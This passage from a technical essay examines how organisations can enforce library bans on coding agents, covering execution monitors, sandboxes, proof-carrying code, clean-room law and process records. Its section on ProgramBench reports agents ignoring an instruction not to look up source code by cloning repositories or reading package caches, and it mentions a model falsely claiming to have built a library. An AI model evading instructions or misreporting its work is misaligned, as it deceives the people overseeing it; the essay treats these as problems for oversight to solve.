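Their idea of a semantic clone is looser than functional equivalence. In their opening example, two functions each deduct an amount from the sender's balance and transfer it. One cancels the deduction if the transfer fails, while the other doesn't check, so the sender can lose the money. Someone looking for reimplementations of a payment library would want to find both, but someone enforcing a rule about safe payments would need to tell them apart.

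Detecting that two programs do the same thing also doesn't settle whether one was derived from the other. *Launder-Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark for tracing agent-rewritten repositories to their sources, addresses this by including independent programs from the same field. Ranking the true source first isn't enough for full credit, since some program always ranks first, even when the real source is not among the candidates. A detector may also decline to name a source if the evidence is too weak. A gate could do the same and send unclear cases to a reviewer, who can ask for the agent's logs.

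## Restricting what code can do at run time

An organisation that can't establish where code came from can still limit what the code does. A run-time restriction limits what running code can reach, such as files, the network or stored passwords. If an organisation banned a web client because it doesn't want a program to send data off the machine, it can cut off the program's network access. The restriction applies whether the agent installed the client, copied it or wrote its own.

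### What a monitor can enforce

An execution monitor watches a running program and intervenes before a forbidden event occurs. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it has access only to the steps the program has taken so far and can respond only by stopping it.

Such a monitor observes one run at a time, so the rule has to judge each run separately. The monitor also can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right, because the program might end before that step. And it has to detect every violation after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up at some finite point in a run and nothing afterwards can undo it. If P(σ) means that the run σ obeys the rule,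 and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, then P is a safety property when

not P(σ) ⇒ for some i, every run that begins with σ[..i] violates P

Access control fits this definition because a violation is a specific forbidden operation. The rule that no user waits forever for a resource does not fit, because a user who has waited a year might still get it tomorrow. If the rule instead limits the wait to ten seconds, it becomes a safety property.

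Hamlen and colleagues compared monitors with static checks, which can enforce only decidable rules. One of their example rules forbids a program to write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. In their model, the boot sector is storage positions 0 to 511. No static check can decide this rule for every program, because a program might run an arbitrary calculation and write to position 0 only if the calculation ends. A monitor doesn't have to predict whether the calculation will end, because it checks the position just before each write and stops the program if the position is below 512.

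The boot-sector rule is co-recursively enumerable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every violation in finite time but may search forever if there is none. Hamlen and colleagues show that monitors can enforce only rules in this class, and not all of those. For example, "no program may ever halt" belongs to the class, but a monitor that can only respond to violations by halting the program can't enforce it, because halting the program is itself a violation.

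A third approach is to rewrite a program before it runs so that it obeys the rule. The rewriter must preserve the behaviour of any program that already obeyed. Suppose a folder contains a secret file, and the rule is that a program must behave exactly as if the file were not there. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare the run with another that never took place, and the two might not correspond step by step. A rewriter can enforce it by replacing the operation that lists the folder with one that leaves out the secret file, without working out whether the original program would have reacted to the file.

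| Mechanism | Rules it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static check | The decidable rules | The program halts within 100 steps |
| Execution monitor | At most the co-recursively enumerable rules | The program never writes to the boot sector |
| Program rewriting | Almost all decidable rules, and some that no monitor can enforce | The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist |
| None of these | | The program halts on at least one input |

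### Why a ban on reimplementation is different

Neither paper discusses library bans, so applying these classes to such bans is an inference from the definitions. "This program never opens a network connection" is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite step, when the program requests a connection. A monitor can refuse that request.

If reimplementing L means giving the same result as L on every input, then "this program does not reimplement L" is not a safety property, because a monitor can never be certain that the program has violated it. As in testing, the program can match L on any number of inputs and then differ on the next. If reimplementing L means that the author wrote the code to imitate L, a run offers even less evidence, because the author's intentions are not events in the run.

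A monitor could enforce a cruder rule that stops any program whose first 1,000 answers all match L's. That rule is a safety property, but it would also stop independent implementations, just as a similarity threshold can.

The opposite requirement, that every answer must match L's, is much easier to enforce because it is a safety property. If L always finishes, a monitor can run L alongside the program and stop the program at the first difference. This could be useful for testing a replacement for a vetted library, although the organisation would still be running L.

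More powerful monitors don't make the ban workable. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor can enforce some rules beyond safety properties if it can hold back a program's actions and release them later. In principle, such a monitor could require each run to depart from L at some point by withholding every answer until the run does so. But a project usually needs one answer before it makes the next call, so it would hang.

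Many actions also need a response from outside the program. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore classifies actions by whether a monitor can block them, insert them, do both or only observe them. For instance, a monitor can block an email, but it can't pretend to send one and then supply the reply the program is waiting for.

Rewriting fails too. Hamlen and colleagues prove that no rewriter can enforce the last rule in the table, and a similar argument works for "Q differs from L on at least one input", even if every program always finishes. Suppose a rewriter R could turn any program Q into a program R(Q) that differs from L somewhere, without changing the behaviour of any Q that already did. Someone could then decide whether Q is equivalent to L:

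1. Try inputs until one, x, gives R(Q)(x) ≠ L(x). The rewriter guarantees that such an input exists.
2. Run Q on x. If Q(x) ≠ L(x), the two are not equivalent.
3. If Q(x) = L(x), the rewriter has changed Q's behaviour. It does that only to programs equivalent to L, so Q is equivalent to L.

No algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs that always finish, so no such rewriter exists.

### Blocking a web client

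Suppose an organisation bans the web client axios so that a tool that compiles reports from customer records can't send those records anywhere. An agent might declare axios, vendor it under another name or write a web client from scratch. It might also write a short script that runs `curl`, a standard command-line program for transferring data.

All of these need a network connection, and an ordinary program has to get one through the operating system. The organisation can therefore deny by default, starting the program with no access and listing any exceptions. In the JavaScript runtime Deno, a program can't open a connection unless the person running it grants permission, for example with the flag `--allow-net=api.example.com`. A list of forbidden operations would be less reliable, because its author would have to think of every route to the network in advance.

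| How the agent gets a web client | Manifest check | Text matching | No network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares axios | Detects it | Detects it only if the gate scans downloaded packages | Connection fails |
| Vendors axios under a new name | Misses it | Detects it while enough text survives | Connection fails |
| Writes a client from scratch | Misses it | Usually misses it | Connection fails |
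| Writes a script that runs `curl` | Misses it | Misses it | Connection fails if the restriction also covers programs that the tool starts |

The declared, vendored and rewritten clients all fail when they request a connection. The restriction doesn't identify any of them as axios, and it would block an approved client too.

### Permissions for parts of a program

Blocking network access for a whole program is too crude if one part of it needs the network. In most programming languages, any function can reach the network by loading the right module, so allowing the program to use the network allows all its code to use it. An object-capability system avoids this by making a reference to an object the permission to use it. Code can use only the objects that it created or that other code passed to it.

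Suppose the reporting tool also needs current exchange rates. This sketch passes network access to one function and not to the other:

```python
def limit_to(host, fetch):
    def limited(url):
        if hostname(url) != host:
            raise PermissionError
        return fetch(url)
    return limited

rates = get_rates(limit_to("rates.example.com", fetch))
report = build_report(records, rates)
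```

`get_rates` can contact one site. `build_report` receives no way to fetch anything, so a web client hidden inside it couldn't connect to anything, whoever wrote it. These limits hold only if `fetch` doesn't follow redirects to other sites and the language blocks every other route to the network. Ordinary Python doesn't meet the second condition, because `build_report` could import the `socket` module and open a connection itself.

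The event-stream attack shows why it is useful to give each part of a program its own permissions. The Copay wallet needed network access, so blocking it for the whole program was not an option. The malicious package, flatmap-stream, was published as a small utility for processing streams of data, which needs no network access. Separate permissions could have kept the package offline, provided that it also couldn't alter the modules that had access.

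WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers and servers can run. Each module has its own memory and can affect the outside world only through imported functions, which the surrounding program supplies. The module lists these imports, so a gate can check them before anything runs. If none of them gives access to the network, the module can't open a connection.

Because a static check can't determine whether a module will ever connect, this one applies a stricter test and checks whether the module has any means of connecting. Hamlen and colleagues call such a substitute a conservative approximation, because it never accepts a violation but rejects some programs that would never commit one. Here it would reject a module that imports a network function and never calls it.

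An import check on ordinary source code offers no such guarantee, because the code can still reach the network by another route.

### Controlling where data may flow

Sometimes a program needs both customer records and the network, and the organisation wants to keep one from reaching the other. Schneider gives a simple rule for this, which forbids sending anything after reading a file. A monitor needs to remember only one fact to enforce it:

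```python
file_read = False

def before(event):
    global file_read
    if event == "read file":
        file_read = True
    if event == "send" and file_read:
        stop_program()
```

The reporting tool could fetch exchange rates before it opens the customer records, but not after. The rule would also stop a harmless program that reads its settings from a file before it sends a request.

A monitor has to be this strict because the exact rule, that no information from the file reaches the network, isn't a safety property. Suppose a program sends the message "ready" if a customer is in debt and sends nothing otherwise. The message contains no customer data, but its presence or absence reveals whether the customer is in debt. Detecting the leak requires knowing what the program would have done with a different file, which a single run doesn't reveal. Schneider notes that monitors meant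 to prevent leaks enforce stricter rules.

Finer-grained systems label data from a sensitive file and carry the label over when the program copies or combines values. The program can then send unlabelled data even after reading the file. A system that labels only copied values would miss the "ready" message, so it also has to account for decisions that depend on sensitive data.

### What the restrictions cost

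Legitimate code often needs the same access as the code an organisation wants to stop. If a project needs to send web requests, the organisation can give network access only to an approved client and require all other code to go through it. A rewritten client that tried to open its own connections would then fail. The agent could still rebuild most of axios on top of the approved client, including its retries and error handling, but every connection would pass through code the organisation trusts.

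Permissions also tend to be coarser than the rules they are meant to enforce. The principle of least privilege holds that each program should have only the access it needs for its task. Schneider points out that the terms operating systems usually provide can define this minimum only coarsely. For example, an organisation may want a tool to send monthly totals but not customers' names, but the operating system handles both as bytes going to an address. Rules written in the application's own terms can be more exact, but someone has to write and maintain them for each application.

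Code can misuse a channel it is allowed to use. If the reporting tool may contact a public file-sharing site, it can upload records to a stranger's account there. Limiting the tool to reading pages from one site reduces how much it can leak but doesn't prevent leaks. A program that can choose among 1,024 pages can reveal up to 10 bits per request to anyone who can see the site's traffic, so it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 requests. Limits on the number and form of requests slow such leaks but also hinder some legitimate use.

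A monitor may also intervene arbitrarily far into a run, and only on some runs, possibly with half the work done, as Hamlen and colleagues note. If the reporting tool tries to connect only on the last day of the year, it will pass its tests in June and the monitor will stop it in December, perhaps with a file half written. A static check would accept or reject the tool before it ran. Monitoring also usually slows a program, because every check takes time.

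### The sandbox itself

A sandbox, an environment that confines a program, is itself software and can have flaws. Attackers have used such flaws to escape from browser sandboxes, containers and virtual machines. An organisation that relies on run-time restrictions therefore still has to trust some code, but it can examine one sandbox closely and use it for everything an agent writes.

Formal proofs can reduce the need for that trust. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on proofs about the small operating-system kernel seL4, announced a proof of confidentiality for the kernel on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture (Proofcraft, 2026). The proof shows that seL4 prevents an application from learning information without authorisation. Together with earlier proofs, it establishes that the kernel's code isolates applications from each other, under a published list of assumptions.

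The details of such proofs matter to anyone who relies on the isolation. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports on AI agents that verified xv6, a small teaching kernel, at the level of its compiled bytes. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it. The finished proofs show that the kernel doesn't crash, but they don't cover leaks from one process to another, which a sandbox has to prevent. The researchers also found a bug in the formal model of the RISC-V processor that their proofs depend on. If such a model is wrong, a valid proof may not hold for the real processor.

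### Demanding a proof before the code runs

A gate can require proof that a program obeys a stated rule instead of enforcing that rule while the program runs. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, whoever supplies the program also supplies the proof. The recipient checks that the proof is valid, applies to this exact code and establishes the right rule. If all three checks pass, the program can run without a monitor for that rule.

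Checking a supplied proof is consistent with Rice's theorem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever opens a connection, but an algorithm can check a given proof in finite time. Hamlen and colleagues explain that the gate decides a property of the code and proof together, and that the proof supplies information the code alone does not. The harder task of producing the proof falls to the supplier, in this case the agent. This gate also rejects some innocent code, since a program may obey the rule but arrive without a valid proof.

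The three versions of axios would again fail at the same point, because each opens connections and no sound proof could show that it doesn't. A compiler can also combine the two approaches by inserting a run-time check wherever it can't prove that an operation is safe.

Until recently, writing such proofs for ordinary software took too much expert labour to be practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the startup Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to look for crashes, and turned each test into a general statement about a compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the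 statement is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it.

The work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs automatically, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML.

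This is strong evidence that a gate could require proofs about what code does, at least for some rules. It is particularly relevant to bans prompted by security flaws. The agents in the SafeLibs project repeated known vulnerabilities when they rewrote C libraries, even after a warning. A proof that no input up to a certain size causes a memory error would rule out that kind of flaw in the tested functions, whether the code is original, copied or new. It wouldn't rule out logic flaws, such as accepting an expired password.

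Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows its published standard, so the proof covers what the code does as well as its safety. In the same project, it wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it conforms to a formal description of the standard interpreter's behavior. The developers still compared the two interpreters by differential testing, and the results agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases.

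### What a proof leaves to trust

The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor, with all library code built into one file. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load shared code when the program starts.

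The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have begun to close part of this gap. In October 2026 they published a proof about an x86 Linux program's run from launch to exit. The program includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which makes the proof much harder. A simple C program typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its first line with glibc on x86 as with the smaller library musl on RISC-V. Comparing two pieces of text takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the glibc version that Zellic had to verify, against 14 instructions with 4 jumps in musl.

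The result still assumes one specific processor, a single thread and no outside interference with the program. It allows the program to crash during start-up, but even then it limits what the program may do, such as what it may print. A proof that a program never opens a connection would be the same general kind of statement, so the method could probably be extended to rules about effects.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the property proved instead of describing software as "formally verified". A reader of the result still has to trust the definitions, the models of the processor and of Linux, and the proof checker. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifying exactly what to prove.

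For a policy gate, this means the organisation should write the rule and leave only the proof to the agent. An agent that wrote both could prove something true but useless. The organisation can also write a rule that is too narrow. For example, a proof that the reporting tool never opens a connection gives no protection if the tool can start `curl`, so the rule must also cover starting other programs.

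## Bans that run-time restrictions do not serve

A run-time restriction can stop code only when the code tries to access something outside itself, such as a file or a network connection. A pure computation needs only processor time, memory and the inputs the program passes to it. Sorting a list, parsing a date and comparing two faces can all be pure computations, and a sandbox can't distinguish a permitted one from a forbidden one.

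Suppose a photo program is allowed to read its user's pictures to make thumbnails, but the program's owner has banned face recognition. If an agent adds a function that compares faces, the program still reads the same files and opens no network connection, so limits on file and network access would not stop it. A limit on processor time could stop the program from training a face-recognition model from scratch. But comparing two faces with a trained model takes a fraction of a second, so a limit strict enough to prevent that would probably stop the thumbnails too.

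Provenance checks work badly on rewritten code. For a ban meant to keep data on the machine, it is largely true that only restrictions on what code can do will close this gap. For most other purposes this is only partly true, and for some it is false.

### Clean rooms

An organisation that bans a library because of its licence cares where the code came from, and running the code in a sandbox doesn't change its origin. The law firm Reed Smith describes the clean room, the established way to reproduce a program's behaviour without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does, but not how. A second team, whose members have never seen the original, writes new code from the specification alone. The process should also produce records to support any later claim of independent creation. A bank might use a clean room to replace an old COBOL system whose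 supplier has closed or keeps raising its fees. The work used to take months or years, so accepting the licence was usually cheaper.

One such rewrite reached a US appeals court in 1992. In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, Judge Walker (1992) recounts how a programmer named Arney took the source code of ADAPTER with him when he left Computer Associates for its competitor Altai. ADAPTER was a component that let a job scheduler run on different operating systems, and Arney used its code to write Altai's equivalent, OSCAR 3.4. About 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER, and apparently nobody else at Altai knew until Computer Associates sued.

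Altai then locked Arney's copy away, excluded him from the project and assigned the rewrite to eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR 3.4. They received a description of the operating-system services involved and replaced the copied parts in about six months. The trial court awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for OSCAR 3.4 but found that the rewrite, OSCAR 3.5, did not infringe, and the appeals court agreed.

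Altai's procedure was looser than the one Reed Smith describes, because Altai kept as much of the old program as it legitimately could. Both courts assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER while writing OSCAR 3.5 and asked only whether the two programs were still too similar, so the separation of staff didn't decide the case.

### The filtering step in *Altai*

None of ADAPTER's source code remained in OSCAR 3.5, so the dispute was about structure, such as how the modules divide the work and what information they pass to each other. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. To separate the two in a program, the court set out three steps:

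1. Break the original program into levels, from single instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. At each level, filter out everything that copyright doesn't protect. This covers ideas, public-domain material and whatever efficiency or outside factors dictate, such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs and common programming practice.
3. Compare what is left with the accused program, and consider how important any copied part is to the original as a whole.

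The filtering step makes much the same correction as the independent controls that Moumoula and colleagues wrote for their rewriting experiment. Walker reasons that if a task has only a few efficient designs, programmers working separately may well choose the same one, so a shared design is poor evidence of copying. The filter would remove almost everything from a CRC-32 implementation, because the standard dictates the polynomial and the starting value, and a lookup table is a common way to speed up the calculation. It would also remove chardet's table of plain substitutes for typographic characters if, as Blanchard argues, the encodings dictate its contents.

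A policy gate can't replace this analysis with a similarity score. A rewrite could score close to zero on JPlag and still copy structure that copyright protects, and a high score could come from code that a court would filter out as unprotected. Deciding which parts of a program are dictated by efficiency takes expertise, and the trial judge in *Altai* appointed an MIT expert to help.

A defendant who wins on copyright can still face other claims. An amended opinion later in 1992 sent Computer Associates' trade-secret claim back to the trial court. Reed Smith warns that avoiding copyright liability through a clean room is no defence against patent claims or claims that someone obtained trade secrets improperly.

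### AI rewrites and the Copilot ruling

Moumoula and colleagues point out that a coding agent removes the separation a clean room depends on, because the same loop that writes the new code can also read the original. An organisation could restore the separation with two agents that have different access. Reed Smith leaves open whether agents can staff both teams, and whether a model that saw the original in training can count as a clean team.

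People also disagree about what to call the result. *Launder-Bench* had agents analyse repositories, rewrite them with the source hidden and repair the rewrites by running them. That sounds much like a clean room, but the paper calls it code laundering and records each rewrite as derived from its source. It adds that these records are technical and don't determine whether a rewrite infringes.

No court has ruled on whether a rewrite is independent creation when an AI system received the original as input, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review from August. The review describes how Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source in an npm package in March 2026. AI rewrites appeared on GitHub within 48 hours, and one reportedly gained 100,000 stars in a day. Anthropic's takedown campaign reached direct copies but not the rewrites. The rewrites' survival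 is little evidence of whether they were legal, because they survived on decentralised platforms outside US jurisdiction.

A September 2026 ruling on GitHub's Copilot doesn't answer the question either. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot and Codex, which were trained on public GitHub code, could reproduce that code without its author's name, copyright notice or licence terms. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their claim under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering such information. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, explains that, on the programmers' own account, the tools create new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

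This ruling is narrower than some reactions to it suggest. The court declined to consider the programmers' separate "input" theory because they had forfeited it. It also didn't have to decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, because the only other claims left in the complaint were two for breach of contract. The subtitle of *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, credits the court with saving AI training. But CCIA acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright liability, and that similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed copyright management information. An agent that strips the licence notice from a vendored file would come much closer to what section 1202(b) forbids than one that writes a new file.

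*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that AI rewriting already undermines copyleft licences. Copyright doesn't protect what a program does, and agents can now cheaply do work that once took skilled engineers years. The paper describes such rewrites as "clean-room by construction", or at least plausibly defensible as clean-room in court. The first description is too strong, because a clean room depends on what the writer had access to, and identical behaviour doesn't show whether one author read the other's code.

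A company that replaces a copyleft library this way may also own less than it expects. Code written entirely by a language model probably has no copyright in the United States or the European Union, because the author must be human, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). Nobody can impose licence terms on code without copyright, so competitors who obtained the replacement might be free to copy it. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are responding by documenting their engineers' contributions and relying more on trade secrets.

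### Process records and ProgramBench's internet experiment

A process record consists of the logs, prompts and workspace contents that show how an agent produced its code. Unlike a similarity score, it can provide evidence about access. In the chardet dispute, for example, the session transcripts showed which old files Claude had read.

A useful record includes the model's name, every prompt, every file the agent read and every command it ran. It should also include a hash of the finished code, so that nobody can attach the record to a different program. The harness should write the record, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In one experiment described earlier, GPT-5.5 reported that it had built a library when it had not.

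Even a complete record needs someone to interpret it. In a version of ProgramBench with internet access, Yang and colleagues told four models not to look up the source code of the programs they were rebuilding. Nine language-model judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then read the full command history of each run. The researchers flagged a task if at least five judges found that the agent had looked up source code or submitted a thin wrapper around the original program.

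Violations were flagged in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the violations by the first three models. Agents did this by cloning the original repository, installing the program through a package manager or reading source files in the package manager's local cache.

The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for those three models, but they may have been more reliable than this suggests. If one dissenting vote counts as disagreement, nine judges who each erred independently on 6% of tasks would disagree on 43% of them. Across all four models, the judges' agreement was 0.57, usually considered moderate, on a standard scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

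Much of the disagreement arose because the rule was unclear about what was allowed. In one run, Sonnet read the cached source of libraries that the original program used, but not the source of the program itself. Five judges considered this a violation and four did not. In another, Sonnet read the project's public API documentation, which four judges considered a violation and five did not. The logs were detailed enough to show what Sonnet had done in both runs.

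An organisation can reduce such disputes with a more precise rule, such as forbidding the agent to read anything in the package cache. A gate can then search the log for those paths automatically. But Yang and colleagues found that more capable models kept finding ways around the instructions, and that it was hard to describe exactly what was permitted, so they blocked internet access entirely. They also prepared each workspace separately so that no source files or version history remained, and before scoring they deleted any file identical to the original program.

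Blocking access restricts what the agent can do while it writes the code, but it doesn't restrict the finished code when it runs. For a licence ban, blocking access makes the process record much more convincing, because a reviewer no longer has to decide whether each web page or cached file was off limits. A person could still paste part of the original into a prompt, so the record has to include the prompts.

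### When the training data contains the original

A network block can't remove what the model learned in training. The complaint in the Copilot case alleges that Copilot's training data included all available public repositories on GitHub. Copyleft libraries are usually public, so a model was probably trained on the code that an organisation most needs it to avoid. A process record can show that an agent didn't open the original during the session, but it can't show that the agent wrote its code without drawing on a copy in the training data.

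Closed software is less of a problem here. In October 2026 a developer released ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate seven Adobe applications, reportedly written with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026), the project describes them as clean-room versions based on public specifications and on observing Adobe's software. It isn't yet clear whether that claim is accurate, or how much of the code Claude wrote. Still, Adobe doesn't publish the source of these applications, so Claude is less likely to have learned it than chardet's.

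Guadamuz asked Opus 5.5 about its abilities, and it answered that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code it was trained on. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the chardet case, in which Claude could describe the old library's internal design from memory.

### Home-made security code and known flaws

Organisations ban home-made security code because it is often poor, so they gain little from searching for its origin. Requiring an approved library is easier than looking for every possible substitute. A gate can check that the login code calls the approved password library, and an agent that is trying to comply has no reason to hide the call. A reviewer or a test still has to confirm that the program acts on the library's result, because code could call the library and then let everyone in.

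Tests catch some mistakes in home-made code. Standard encryption methods come with published inputs and correct outputs, which quickly reveal wrong arithmetic. They don't reveal whether a program uses the method safely. For example, a stream cipher encrypts a message m by combining it with a secret sequence k, giving c = m ⊕ k. If an agent's code uses the same k for two messages, then

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

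An eavesdropper who knows one message can therefore work out the other without the key. Both messages still decrypt correctly, so a test that encrypts and decrypts them would pass. An experienced reviewer would probably spot the mistake because it is well known.

Run-time restrictions can help here by keeping the organisation's keys in a separate service that does all the encryption, so that home-made code elsewhere in the program cannot misuse them. That code could still make up its own key or skip encryption, unless the service also controls where the data goes.

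Known vulnerabilities are also mainly a problem of quality. Agents in the SafeLibs project repeated old flaws even after a warning, so a rewrite needs testing as much as the original did. A sandbox limits the damage from a flaw but doesn't repair it. An image decoder without network access can still crash or return a corrupted picture. Whoever wrote the code, it can be checked with review, proofs of memory safety and tests that use the inputs known to trigger each flaw. Run-time restrictions are a better remedy for malicious packages, because theft usually needs access that they can block, as in the event-stream attack.

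An approved-supplier rule is about who will maintain the code, which a sandbox cannot determine. A gate can check declared packages against a list of approved suppliers. But when an agent writes a replacement for a package, the organisation becomes its own supplier, and it should name a team to fix problems in the code.

### Withholding data and restricting the language

Some bans forbid the function itself, whoever wrote the code. An organisation can often prevent a pure computation by withholding the data it needs. To identify people in photographs, a program needs the photographs, a trained model and reference pictures of known people. The photo program in the earlier example needs only the photographs to make thumbnails, so its owner can use a run-time restriction on files to keep trained models and reference pictures out of its reach. Even a well-written comparison function would then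 have little to compare the photographs with. This restriction works best when the permitted task doesn't need the same data. A photo program that also stores captions, for example, could build its own reference collection from the names its users type.

Restricting the programming language can also rule out some functions, but replacing one general-purpose language with another does not rule out any, because both can express the same computations. When Yang and colleagues made the models in ProgramBench switch languages, most did no worse, and the share of runs that used Python rose from 36% to 51%.

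A language can prevent people from writing a function only if it lacks something the function needs. Regular expressions in the strict sense, which describe patterns in text, can't check whether brackets match at every depth of nesting, because that requires unlimited counting. A language for business reports could similarly offer only filters, sums and averages.

Even a small language can be powerful, though. A long enough program that uses only AND, OR and NOT can compute any function of a fixed number of bits. The organisation would therefore also have to limit program length, and check that its legitimate tasks can still be done within that limit.

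### Limiting what the model knows

A model's developer could try to prevent a function by limiting what the model knows. Data filtering removes selected material before training, while unlearning trains a finished model to suppress what it has learned. Most organisations use models that someone else trained, so they would depend on the developer for either method. Unlearning is generally less dependable than filtering, because researchers have repeatedly recovered the suppressed knowledge with a little further training.

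Filtering has to find every copy of the material. Schott, Ponta and colleagues found hidden copies of vulnerable library versions in about half of the popular Java projects they examined. A filter that removed only a library's own repository would probably leave many copies in other projects.

Even perfectly filtering a library's source code out of the training data would be unlikely to prevent reimplementation. The agents in ProgramBench and MirrorCode rebuilt programs at least partly from documentation and observed behaviour. In Lexo, a model given only example inputs and outputs did as well without the library's name as with it. These models had probably seen many of the originals in training, so the results don't show what a filtered model could do. But writing a date parser requires only ordinary knowledge of programming and calendars, and a developer could hardly remove that knowledge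 without ruining the model for other work.

Filtering training data is more promising for functions that depend on rare specialist knowledge, because the filter has specific material to remove. The agent would also need to work without internet access, or it could look up what the model lacks.

Filtering could be more useful for licence bans, where it doesn't have to prevent the model from writing the function. A model trained without chardet's source would make a much better clean team than one trained on it. The developer would have to document what the training data excluded, so that the process record covered the model's training as well as the agent's session.

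### Remedies by purpose

The table matches each purpose of a ban with the remedy that serves it best and the problems that remain.

| Purpose of the ban | Best remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data on the machine | Restrict network and file access at run time | Leaks through permitted channels, and flaws in the sandbox |
| Avoid a licence's terms | Use a library with acceptable terms, or a clean room with blocked access to the original and a full process record | The model may have learned the original in training, and courts haven't settled the status of AI rewrites |
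| Avoid known vulnerabilities | Review the code, test it with inputs that trigger the known flaws and prove memory safety where practical | New flaws, and old flaws that other inputs trigger |
| Keep out malicious packages | Give each part of the program only the access it needs | Harm through access that the part legitimately needs |
| Use only approved suppliers | Check packages against a list and name a team to maintain agent-written code | Undeclared copies and rewrites that nobody maintains |
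| Prevent home-made security code | Require an approved library, keep keys in a separate service and have an expert review the code | Misuse of the approved library, and home-made code that the reviewer misses |
| Prevent a forbidden function | Withhold the data or trained models it needs, or use a restricted language | Permitted tasks that need the same data or the same language features |
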